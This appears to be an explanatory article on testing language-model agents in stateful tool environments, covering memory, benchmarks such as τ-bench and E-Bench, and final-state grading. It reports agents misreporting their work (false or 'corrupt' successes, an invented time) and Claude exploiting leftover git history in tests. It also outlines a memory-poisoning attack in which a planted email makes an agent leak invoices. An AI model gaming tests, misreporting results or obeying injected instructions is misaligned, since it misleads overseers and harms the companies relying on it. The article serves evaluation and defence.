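# Evaluating language model agents on stateful tool-use tasks and against memory poisoning

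## Tool-using agents, environment state and memory

A language model agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, a program executes it, and the model reads the result, repeating until the model stops. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches a mailbox or transfers money. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can therefore make mistakes that change databases, files and bank accounts. Many agents also keep a memory, which consists of notes from past jobs that they use in later ones. Testing such an agent requires checking both the records it changes and the notes it keeps.

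### One run of an invoice agent

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its mailbox and accounts software, and the finance manager asks it to pay this month's invoice from Halden Paper. At this point, the model's context window, which is the text it can take in at once, contains the request, a description of the available tools and some standing instructions from the company, but nothing from the mailbox or the accounts.

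The model first outputs a tool call, `search_mail(sender="Halden Paper")`, which consists of a function name and arguments. The program around the model runs the search and adds the result to the context window. The result is one email with invoice 1043 for €2,400 attached. Another call retrieves Halden's bank account from the company's supplier table. The model then calls `pay_invoice` with the invoice number, the amount and the account. The accounts software makes the transfer and changes the record of invoice 1043 from unpaid to paid. It also returns a short message, which researchers call an observation, with a payment number and the new status. The model reads it, makes no further calls, and tells the manager that it has paid the invoice. Everything from the request to the reply is one session, meaning a single task in a fresh context window.

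Tool calls easily go wrong, and *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors that models make in them into seven types. Software can catch several of these before the call runs, such as an invented function name or text where the tool expects a true-or-false value. A wrong value in a valid field is harder to catch. For example, if a model making a transfer enters a real account number that belongs to somebody else, the call is well formed and the money goes to the wrong person.

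An agent's final reply is also weak evidence that it completed its task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of its run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### The environment as a changing state

The environment is everything outside the agent that its tools can read or change. Its state, s, is the content of all those records at a given moment. An action a turns one state into another and produces an observation o:

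T: (s, a) → (s′, o)

For the invoice agent, the state *s* includes the mailbox, the supplier table, the list of invoices and the bank balance. The action *a* is the `pay_invoice` call. The new state *s′* is the same set of records with invoice 1043 paid and the balance €2,400 lower, and the observation *o* is the confirmation message.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to simulated customer-service desks. Its transition is a deterministic Python function, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. A second language model plays the customer, and its messages vary from run to run. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the transition more generally, as a probability distribution over next states. This suits a live system better because the state can change without any action by the agent, as when new mail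 arrives in a real mailbox.

The agent sees only observations and has to infer the rest of the state s. If a clerk paid invoice 1043 by hand this morning, the state includes that payment, but the agent learns of it only by making a call that returns the invoice's status. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, and the decision-maker has only partial information about the current state. *ProgAgent* (2026) divides the total state into an environment part (databases, files, tools) and an interaction part (instructions, past observations, reasoning). The way the agent calls its tools also affects the interaction part. If the model calls tools one at a time, every raw result is added to the context window, whereas if it writes a short program that calls them, it can print only the lines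 it needs.

An environment also enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent. In the airline desk that Yao and colleagues built, the booking tool returns an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. The baggage allowance appears only in a written policy, and the tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Similarly, most accounts software would reject an invoice number that does not exist but let the invoice agent enter any valid bank account.

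### Memory between sessions

When the next session starts, the context window no longer holds the last one, and ordinarily nothing in the model itself has changed. What the agent learned on Monday reaches Friday only if something outside the model has kept it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, reduce this to two operations. After session t, the memory system updates its store M:

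M_t = U(M_{t−1}, session t)

Before session t begins, the system retrieves whatever it finds relevant to the new request:

c_t = R(M_{t−1}, request)

Here "session t" means the whole record of the session, including what the tools returned. The store M_0 is empty, and the retrieved text c_t goes into the context window with the request. Suppose the agent reads an email on Monday about Halden's new bank details, and the update stores the note "this supplier changed its bank account" with the new number. On Friday the manager asks for another payment to Halden. Retrieval adds the note to the context window, so the model reads it before opening any email.

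In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) stresses that a well-designed update U appends new entries but also summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. Each of these additional steps can lose information. For example, an early instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round of summarising and be gone by the third. In the invoice case, the most important detail to keep is the source of the claim, which is often missing. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking the origin of stored entries. The note about Halden may therefore read the same on Friday whether the new number came from the finance manager or an unknown sender.

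Retrieval can fail even when the memory was updated correctly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal assistants learn how their users like to be helped, over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users. Three of the memory systems searched their stores with the user's latest message and returned the closest matches. Across a sample of test inputs, those systems gave the model an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases. A simpler system, which pasted its entire notes file into the prompt, did so in 60 of 111. Language models made these judgements, and Li and colleagues traced the cause in only two cases. In both, every store held the preference, but the three searches failed to return it.

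The two equations simplify the timing of retrieval and writing. As Hu and colleagues note, some systems retrieve once at the start of a task and others retrieve throughout it. Systems can also write mid-session. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks a directory of files before it starts a task and adds to those files as it works. In such a system, M_t is the store at the end of session t.

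### Two kinds of persistence

The record of the paid invoice and the note about Halden's bank account both persist after the session, the first as environment state and the second as agent memory. Li and colleagues use a separate equation for each, one describing how tool actions change the environment and the other how the memory system records the exchange.

They have different writers. The accounts software writes the invoice record, and it does so in the same way whether the agent calls the tool or a clerk presses the button. The memory system writes the note, and what decides its content varies. Du distinguishes fixed rules (summarise every so many turns, for example), a model that decides for itself by calling memory functions, and a policy that the system has learned through training. Dash and colleagues classify writes by what sets them off:

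- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model;
- compaction, in which the system condenses a long history because the context window is full or the session is over;
- a finished job that the agent turns into a reusable procedure.

When an agent is explicitly told what to remember, the instruction determines the content of the memory. Otherwise the model's own judgement shapes the content, which may be stored without anyone at the company having approved the wording. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude request file operations, but the developer's application carries them out, so the application can check each request first.

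The ledger and the note also have different readers. An accountant, an auditor and the agent itself can all look up invoice 1043, but ordinarily only the model in a later session reads the note. Some products also let users read the memory store. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a memory that people can inspect topic by topic and edit or delete. Still, an auditor reconciling the ledger would have no reason to look at the note.

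Resetting the environment means restoring every database, file and account to a saved starting point. Anthropic's guide recommends a clean environment for every trial, partly because leftovers can inflate scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a log of code changes) left by earlier trials. Resetting memory means emptying the store or restoring a saved copy, and doing the same for any summaries the system has since built from the entries. Experimenters can reset the environment or the memory separately. Li and colleagues include a "No Memory" condition that keeps the world as it stood at that point in the user's history and clears only the memory. Pausing memory is weaker than either reset. Anthropic explains that when a user pauses Claude's memory, the existing memory stays in place but Claude neither uses it nor adds to it, so in the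 notation above, U and R stop while M remains.

Resetting only the environment or only the memory can leave the false account details in place. If the company only restores invoice 1043 to unpaid, the note stays in memory, and the agent may pay the invoice again into the new account. If the company only clears the memory, the next session uses the account in the supplier table. This helps only if the agent left the table unchanged on Monday. If the agent also "corrected" Halden's entry, the new account is part of the environment state, and clearing the memory does not remove it.

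### The parts around the model

The scaffold is the program around the model, including its prompts, planner, memory and retry rules. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributes an agent's behaviour to the base model and the scaffold together, and counts the tools as part of the environment. Under this division, two agents with the same tools differ only in their model or scaffold, and a test score always reflects both.

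A planner is the part of the scaffold that writes or revises a plan before or while the agent acts. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to find the invoice, compare it with the order, check the account and pay. A judge is a model that assesses an attempt. Inside a scaffold, its verdict can trigger a retry or determine which of several attempts to keep.

Search means producing several candidate plans, actions or full attempts and choosing among them. Producing plans takes only computation, but three full attempts at paying an invoice each need a separate copy of the accounts, because a real transfer may not be reversible.

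The grader is the benchmark's procedure for deciding the official score, and it may be fixed code or a model. It is outside the agent, and its score has no effect on the run, unlike a judge's verdict, which can change what the agent does next.

The inference budget is the total resources used to run a task, which researchers measure in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), model calls, environment steps, money or time. Li and colleagues, for instance, allow 40 model calls per user message and 8,192 output tokens per call. Planning, judging and searching all use this budget, so an agent that does all three may score higher simply because it used more resources.

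### Two questions about the invoice agent

To check whether the agent did the task, a tester inspects the accounts. They should show that invoice 1043 was paid exactly once, for €2,400, into Halden's own account, and that no other record changed. The tester can check this after a single session that starts from a known state, though one success does not show how often the agent would succeed.

Anyone can email a company whose agent reads its email, and a stranger's text may change what the agent does later. Yang and colleagues describe a message containing a false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the message may leak one invoice, which is a case of prompt injection. If the memory system stores the instruction as a preference, the agent may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the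 context window, which is memory poisoning. Testing for this takes a series of sessions, with memory carried from each to the next. The first session may reveal nothing, because the agent can pay the right invoice correctly in the same session that it stores the false preference.

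## How stateful environments and tasks are built

Researchers test agents like the invoice agent in an artificial workplace with invented records, working tools, written rules and someone who makes requests. On a company's real accounts, a failed run could send money to a stranger, and a successful one would leave no unpaid invoice for the next attempt. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in an artificial workplace, together with a grader. Its designers decide who can change the records, how the agent issues its tool calls, and whether people or models write the tasks. Those decisions affect how closely the test resembles real work and how well teams can reproduce each other's scores.

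### Building one task

The customer-service environments in τ-bench illustrate the usual steps. The first is to create a snapshot, a saved copy of every record before the agent acts. Yao and colleagues designed the tables for a shop and an airline by hand, used GPT-4 to write code that fills them with invented records, and fixed the bugs in that code. The shop's snapshot has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline's has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

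The tools are Python functions that read or change those records. For example, the function for exchanging items in a delivered order checks that the order's status is "delivered", that the order contains the items the customer wants to give back, and that the replacements match those items and are in stock. If a check fails, the function returns an error message and makes no exchange.

The agent also receives a written policy, because it needs to know some rules before it makes a call. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should ask about all the items before exchanging any. In one failed run, GPT-4o exchanged a single item and then could not exchange the other. Yao and colleagues tested the policy's effect by removing it from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, where common sense is a fair guide. At the airline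 it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, since an agent cannot guess the free baggage allowance for each membership tier.

Each task consists of an instruction for the customer and an answer key, and the agent sees neither. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. The policy permits only one, and the return saves $54.04 against $41.64 for the exchange, so the only correct outcome is a return of the water bottle. The answer key lists the calls that change records. Running them on the snapshot s₀ gives the goal state s*:

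s* = T(… T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ)

T is the transition defined earlier, but it returns only the new state. For Mei Davis, n is 1. The agent may look up any number of records, but the final database must equal s*.

The hard part is ensuring that each task permits only one outcome. If the instruction does not specify a payment method, the customer may choose a different one in each run, and the final databases will then differ even if the agent did nothing wrong. Yao and colleagues wrote a draft instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity, and repeated this until they found no more. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. They concede that this may bias the tasks, since the ambiguities they noticed depended on the behaviour of one agent.

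The model that plays the customer receives its instruction and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls or the database. It ends the run by outputting a stop signal. A fixed script would be more repeatable, but it would have no reply to a question its author did not foresee.

The tester reloads the snapshot before the next run. Otherwise, the second agent to serve Mei Davis would find the water bottle already returned. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of business tasks from the software company Salesforce, combines a standard snapshot with small task-specific additions. A task about a frozen bank account needs only a few lines added to the records that all payment tasks share.

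### Why the order of calls matters

Some tools need no state. A function that converts miles to kilometres always returns the same answer for the same input, so the observation o depends only on the action a, and o = f(a). In most office work, the observation also depends on the state s, so o = f(s, a). A well-formed call can then fail because of something the agent did or did not do several steps earlier.

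Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, a benchmark from Apple, built such dependencies into a simulated phone. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a text message while cellular service is off and the phone is in low battery mode. A successful run might go like this:

1. The agent calls the messaging tool, which returns a connection error.
2. It tries to turn on cellular service, which fails because of low battery mode.
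3. It turns off low battery mode.
4. It turns on cellular service, this time successfully.
5. It repeats the call from step 1, and the phone sends the message.

The calls in steps 1 and 5 are identical, but the state differs. A test that compared single calls with an answer key would mark step 1 as correct even though no message was sent. The user never mentioned the battery, so the agent has to work out the dependency from the errors and return to the original request. Of the 34 tools in ToolSandbox, 44% read, change or depend on such a state. In some of the benchmark's 1,032 scenarios, Lu and colleagues withhold a tool the task needs to see whether the agent admits it cannot finish or invents the missing information.

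Repeating a tool call can also do harm if the call changes state, though repeating a stateless one, such as converting miles to kilometres, is harmless. Banerjee and colleagues describe a run in which the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It told the customer the right things and made the right calls in the right order, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

### Customers who can act too

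In τ-bench the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom desk where the customer does much of the work, as callers to real technical helplines do. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 for a simulated phone. If the customer has no mobile data abroad, the agent may have to enable roaming in the company's system and then ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. Because both parties' actions change the shared state, researchers call this a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.

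Barres and colleagues also ran the same tasks without a customer to measure how hard it is for an agent to guide someone else. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools itself. Success rates were 18 percentage points higher for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for its o4-mini than when the agent had to work through the customer. Both models are now old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest, but the method can still separate poor reasoning from poor communication.

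Simulated customers also make mistakes. Two annotators read each conversation in a sample from τ²-bench and marked the errors made by the model playing the customer. They found at least one error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Most errors were harmless, but some made the task impossible, in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. If the 13% airline rate held for a whole test, a flawless agent would score about 87%.

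Barres and colleagues attribute the better telecom figure to the customer's phone. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulated customer reads it with a tool, so it doesn't have to make up an answer. This explanation is plausible, but the desks also have different tasks, and the error counts are small, with six serious errors in 50 shop conversations and three in 50 telecom conversations. Lu and colleagues offer cleaner evidence for a different remedy, because they changed only the simulated customer's instructions. When the instructions gave just a goal, the simulated customer invented facts in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. Adding sample dialogues and details of what the customer does and does not know reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%.

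### Agents that write programs

In AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024), the agent receives a written request and carries it out by writing Python code that operates imitation versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. There is no simulated customer. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps have 457 functions and store data about roughly 100 invented people in 101 database tables. The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, and the average solution uses 1.8 apps and about 50 lines of code. Of these tasks, 417 require apps that do not appear in the training tasks, which tests whether the agent can learn an unfamiliar tool from its documentation.

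The way models call tools can change which one scores highest on the same tasks. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models twice on the same tasks, once with ordinary tool calls and once with the option of calling those tools from Python. A program can loop over a thousand emails in one step and keep the raw results out of the context window. All 11 models did better with the Python option, and the average number of calls per task fell from 60 to 16. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1% and from third place to first. The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering long lists and smallest on tasks that depended on an exact limit, such as whether a room is big enough.

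### Tasks written by people and by machines

Writing tasks by hand is slow, which is why τ-bench has only 165. For the telecom desk, Barres and colleagues wrote small components and combined them with a program. Each component has a function that creates a problem (turn airplane mode on), one or more tool calls that solve it (turn it off), and a check on the final state (the phone has service). The program chooses compatible components, runs their problem-creating functions, and verifies that the checks pass after the full solution but not before. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The resulting answer keys are almost certain to be achievable, and designers can make a task harder by adding problems. But the tasks all come from 15 groups of components, so the combinations may contain little that is new to a model that has mastered each component.

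Models write most of E-Bench. Its three workplaces imitate products of the Chinese company Tencent: the game *Honor of Kings*, the streaming service QQ Music and the conferencing tool Tencent Meeting. A model fills the tables in order of dependence, artists before albums and albums before songs, and the database rejects any record that refers to something that doesn't exist. Scripts then repair remaining faults, such as dates in the wrong order.

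To create a task, Claude Opus 4.7 receives a temporary copy of the database with full search access. It explores the records, chooses a goal, carries out the changes, and writes the request that a user might have made. The difference between the database before and after becomes the answer key. The request states a rule without its result, for example asking for all the unavailable songs among the user's favourites. The agent being tested cannot search the database and must find the songs through the app's ordinary tools. To check each task, three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, attempt it with full search access, and Zheng and colleagues keep it only if at least two reproduce the recorded changes. The resulting 323 tasks change 25 database rows on average, and one changes 221.

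Checking whether models agree is a good way to catch execution errors. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a request has only one reasonable reading, because models trained on similar text may misread it in the same way. Outsiders cannot check the requests for ambiguity because Zheng and colleagues keep the tasks private so that nobody can train on them.

CRM-Agent-Bench takes its tasks from existing workflows. Some come from five customer-management applications that Salesforce developed with practitioners, and the rest from a public collection of example agents. Each task has a reference solution that must reach the required state from a fresh environment. The benchmark is distinctive because 165 of its 555 tasks also specify what must not happen, such as a forbidden call or a change to another customer's record.

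| Benchmark | Tasks | Workplace | User | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (2024) | 165 | Shop and airline desks | Simulated by a model | Written policy with one permitted outcome |
| ToolSandbox (2024) | 1,032 | Phone assistant with 34 tools | Simulated by a model | Settings that other tools depend on |
| AppWorld (2024) | 750 | Nine everyday apps | Written request only | Programs that work across apps |
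| τ²-bench (2025) | 114 new | Telecom desk, plus the two older desks | Simulated, with its own tools | A customer who changes the state |
| E-Bench (2026) | 323 | Game, music and meeting products | Written request only | Answer keys recorded from executed solutions |
| CRM-Agent-Bench (2026) | 555 | Nine business domains | Simulated by a model | Declared limits on what may change |

### What repeats exactly and what varies

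In most of these designs, as in τ-bench, the snapshot and the tool code are deterministic. A grader that compares databases is deterministic too, although some benchmarks also use a model to assess what the agent told the customer.

The agent itself is not deterministic. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. E-Bench has no simulated customer and gives each of three attempts a fresh copy of the database, so nearly all the variation between attempts must come from the model or the service that runs it. The strongest model, Kimi K3, solved 88% of tasks at least once but only 59% all three times. Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation. Banerjee and colleagues did this wherever a model allowed it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but 30 tasks had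 a different result in the second round.

A simulated customer adds a second source of randomness, and live services add a third. Lu and colleagues wrote most of their tools in Python but used outside web services where they had to. An outside provider can change its data or shut down, and resetting the environment cannot undo either.

Live services contain messy real data, and a team has to use them to learn how an agent copes with today's web. A synthetic workplace is much better suited to repeated tests of agents that change records, because a team can't restore a real mailbox and bank account to the same state a thousand times. Real customer data also raises privacy problems.

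Synthetic workplaces have their own problems, one of which is ambiguity in the written policy. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for points in the τ²-bench policies where a competent employee could defend more than one action. The airline policy allows a passenger with a basic economy ticket to upgrade the cabin but not to change flights. It does not specify whether a passenger who has upgraded may then change flights. Some agents tried this and others refused, but the answer key accepted only one choice. Such ambiguities affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. Without those seven tasks, GPT-5's score would have risen from 60.0% to 64.5%, and two other models' scores would have risen by less than one point each.

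The shop's policy is also ambiguous in places, but its tools stop the agent from acting on the doubtful reading, because once an order has changed, its new status blocks further changes. The airline's rules are too intertwined for such simple checks, and according to its policy, the tools do not verify eligibility for refunds. Cao suggests that complicated rules and permissive tools together cause the problem, but acknowledges that comparing only the shop and the airline cannot separate the two factors. If this is right, realism and repeatability conflict even without a live service, because the more a policy resembles those of real companies, the harder it is to guarantee one correct outcome.

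### Corrected editions and current scores

Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agents at Princeton University, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. It offers a clean subset of the other 26. The scores in Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* include 32.1% at the low end and 83.1% at the high end, so the subset still distinguishes weak agents from strong ones. It is much less useful for comparing strong agents, because others score 80.8% and 78.5%, and a single task changes a score by nearly four points.

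Sierra (2026), the company behind the series, released a corrected edition called τ³-bench in March 2026, using fixes from outside audits and from users of the benchmark. Cao counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with ambiguous rules, but the policy itself stayed the same. The revised answer key allows upgrading and then changing flights in one task and rules it out in another, with each customer's instructions adjusted to match. This fixes the two tasks, but the policy remains ambiguous for anyone writing a new one. τ²-bench also still has faulty graders. *Veritas* (2026) found 33 tasks whose grader fails an agent that takes no action but passes at least one slightly wrong solution.

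Several editions of τ²-bench are now in use, so scores reported in two papers may not measure the same thing. *MAD-OPD* (2026), for example, uses the corrected airline and shop tasks with the original telecom tasks, and simulates the customer with Claude Opus 4.6, while Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1. A difference between their results could therefore come from the agents, the tasks or the simulated customers.

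With that caution, the telecom desk now appears too easy to distinguish leading models. In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of its tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page now lists Claude Opus 4.6 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The page collects scores from elsewhere, so the settings may differ, but the 0.4-point gap is equivalent to less than half of one of the desk's 114 tasks. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers, uses the airline desk to check whether the same model performs equally well at different providers, and states that it is not measuring model capability. GPT-5.1 led its table in November 2026 with 80.0%.

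Sierra responded by adding harder banking tasks in τ³-bench. The agent must find the relevant rules among 698 company documents, some of which mention tools missing from its tool list. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2, the best model at release, solved about 25% of these tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Search was therefore only part of the problem, since the agent often failed to apply rules it had been given. These scores date from March 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

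E-Bench also left even the best model room to improve when Zheng and colleagues published it. The 11 models tested scored from 34.5% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 73.8% (Kimi K3), with four above 66% and the fifth at 52%. The 16 systems tested on CRM-Agent-Bench scored closer together, between 64.3% and 83.6%. The best eight are within three points, or 16 tasks, of each other. About twice as many tasks changed result between two rounds with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a single run cannot rank those eight reliably. Repetition helps a little, since Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in all three rounds, but systems with similar scores kept changing order. Results also differ more between domains than the totals suggest. On customer support, the average system solved only 56% of tasks, and the best score, 68%, came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranked twelfth overall.

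## Checking success from the final state

A final-state check compares the records before and after a run, regardless of the steps the agent took. Benchmark designers have to decide which differences count as success, and the same run can pass under one sensible rule and fail under another.

### The difference between two snapshots

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark of 224 office tasks on imitation versions of Slack, Google Calendar and two other products. It copies every table before and after a run, then compares the copies to find what changed. The changes are every row that the run added or deleted, and every row that kept its identifying key but changed its content.

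When the invoice agent does its job correctly, D contains three changes:

- invoice 1043 goes from unpaid to paid;
- the payments table gains a row for €2,400 to Halden Paper's account;
- the balance of the company's current account falls by €2,400.

A strict rule requires D to equal a single reference difference D*, which the designers record from a correct solution:

D = D*

τ-bench applies the same rule in another form by requiring the final database to equal the goal state s*. Zheng and colleagues also use this rule for E-Bench and give no partial credit, so an agent fails the task that changes 221 rows even if it gets 220 of them right.

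A looser rule uses two sets, the changes N that the task needs and the changes P that it permits:

N ⊆ D ⊆ P

The left half requires the agent to do the job, and the right half requires it to do nothing else. The items in N and P can be descriptions instead of exact rows, such as "a payment of €2,400 to Halden from either company account". Pysklo and colleagues write theirs as short assertions that each specify a kind of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of rows that should match. The agent fails the task if D contains a change that no assertion covers, unless the change affects only fields that the designers chose to ignore, such as "last updated" times.

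### Four endings for the invoice run

Suppose the company also has a reserve account, and its instructions let the agent pay suppliers from either one. The reference solution used the current account. The task requires invoice 1043 to be marked as paid and exactly one new payment of €2,400 to reach Halden's account. Either of the company's balances may fall by the same amount. Some benchmarks check only that the required changes happened, so the table includes that version too.

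| Ending | Needed changes only (N ⊆ D) | Strict (D = D*) | Looser (N ⊆ D ⊆ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment from the current account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct payment, and the agent also rewrites Halden's postal address | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct payment from the reserve account | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No action | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The strict rule wrongly fails the payment from the reserve account because its designers recorded only one of two acceptable outcomes. The check on needed changes wrongly passes the run with the rewritten address. Only the looser rule classifies all four runs correctly, and it does so only because its designers allowed for payment from the reserve account.

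The looser rule also depends on counting payments correctly. If the agent pays Halden twice, once from each account, each change matches something on the permitted list, and the run fails only because the rule requires "exactly one new payment".

An agent that does nothing fails here because the task requires a change. If somebody had already paid invoice 1043, the agent should leave the records alone and tell the manager. D* would then be empty, so an agent that never started would pass under every rule in the table.

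Evaluators also have to decide whether to give partial credit. Pysklo and colleagues report a pass rate, which is the percentage of tasks with every assertion satisfied and no unexplained change. They also report a score that gives credit for each satisfied assertion but drops to zero for a task with any unexplained change. The two measures can rank models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 and passed 52% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8 and passed 67%. A company that needs tasks fully completed would care more about the pass rate.

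### Other ways to grade a run

A grader can instead compare the agent's calls with a reference sequence. If the reference searches the mailbox before the supplier table, an invoice agent that searches them in the opposite order fails even if it pays correctly. An agent can also make the right call without producing the intended change, as in the first attempt to send the text message in ToolSandbox. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) says that τ-bench, τ²-bench and AppWorld check the final state because agents can complete a task by different valid routes.

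Under the rule that Yao and colleagues set out for τ-bench, the whole final database must equal s*. Some later descriptions of the benchmark do not fit this rule. Lu and colleagues write that it requires one predetermined sequence of actions, and Pysklo and colleagues write that it ignores changes to unrelated records.

AppWorld checks the state with unit tests, which are small programs that each test one condition, such as "the payments table has exactly one row for invoice 1043". A set of tests can express the looser rule if some of them look for unexpected changes, as AppWorld's do. But a test covers only the cases its author considered. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs in real software. One bug concerned missing values in two columns of data. The test used only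 rows in which both values were missing, so it passed a repair that failed when only one was missing.

Lu and colleagues use milestones, which are events that must happen during the run. The scenario about sending a text message without cellular service has four:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
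3. After both of these, the agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments.
4. The message database then contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the expected text.

The grader rates how closely each turn of the run matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that respects the required order and has the highest average match, and this average is score₊. Lu and colleagues also define minefields, events that must not happen, and compute score₋ for them in the same way. The final score is

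score = score₊ × 1[score₋ = 0]

where the last factor is 1 if the run matched no minefield and 0 otherwise. In one scenario, the agent needed the current time but had no tool that could supply it. GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, which was a minefield, so it scored 0. A final-state check would have missed this because the calculation changes no record.

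Milestones also show how far a failed run got, but they bring back some of the rigidity of a reference sequence. The second and third milestones above require particular calls, so an agent that found the phone number another legitimate way would lose credit.

A model can also grade the agent by reading the transcript, the final records or both. It can assess things that are hard to check with a database query, such as whether the agent gave the customer a correct reason for refusing a refund. Pysklo and colleagues object that a model can reach different verdicts on repeated readings and favour style over correctness. Some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, have no answer, and the agent should say so. Zhu and colleagues found that the grading model accepted an empty reply on these tasks.

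*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* uses a model to read the whole transcript and infer what the database would contain, instead of running a working database behind the tools. A second model-based step compares the inferred records with the scenario's requirements. Inferring the records saves the labour of building a backend, but a mistake in them can make the grade wrong.

### What the final records leave out

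While looking for Halden's email, the invoice agent might open a confidential payroll file. Reading the file would not change D. *GroundEval* (2026) gives a case where the forbidden read also affects the answer. A user asks whether an employee called Morgan could have known that a client was likely to leave, using only what Morgan could see on 5 March. An agent that finds the client in a report from 12 March may answer yes. The client was at risk, but the agent used a document that the question ruled out.

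A change that the agent later reverses can also disappear. The agent might pay the wrong supplier, notice the mistake and cancel the payment. Real accounting software would normally keep both entries, but a simple simulation may delete the row. D also leaves out any note the agent saves for later sessions, unless the tester counts the memory store as part of the state.

A final-state check catches only some of an agent's false statements. If the agent says it has paid invoice 1043 but hasn't, the check fails the run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this a false success. If the agent pays correctly but wrongly tells the manager that the invoice was for €2,000, the run still passes because the records are right.

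Checking the final state also fails to reveal when an agent succeeded by luck. An agent that copies the bank details from an email without checking them against the supplier table ends in the correct state whenever the email is genuine.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often successful runs on τ-bench have such problems. They ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each task. GPT-5 then read every transcript together with the policy and the answer key. It checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They called a run a "corrupt success" if it passed the benchmark but failed any of these checks.

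By this standard, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% of Mistral Large 3's in the shop and 78% at the airline. The extra checks also changed the ranking. In the shop, Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking by 68% to 61% on the benchmark's own scoring, but lost by 16% to 27% when only clean runs counted. Some runs passed by accident because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent never carried out the action, and the unchanged database happened to match the answer key.

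These rates depend on the judgement of GPT-5, which graded its own transcripts as well as its competitors'. People confirmed 89.3% of a random sample of 150 of its judgements, and between 93.8% and 95.2% of the 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt. Reviewing the flagged runs shows that false alarms were rare, but not how many violations GPT-5 missed. The six checks also count every fault equally, so an agent that misstates a rule gets the same verdict as one that grants a forbidden refund. Nearly half of the violations in Kimi K2 Thinking's corrupt airline runs were misstatements of policy. The 27–78% range is therefore a better measure of how often successful agents did something wrong than of how often they did harm.

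### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

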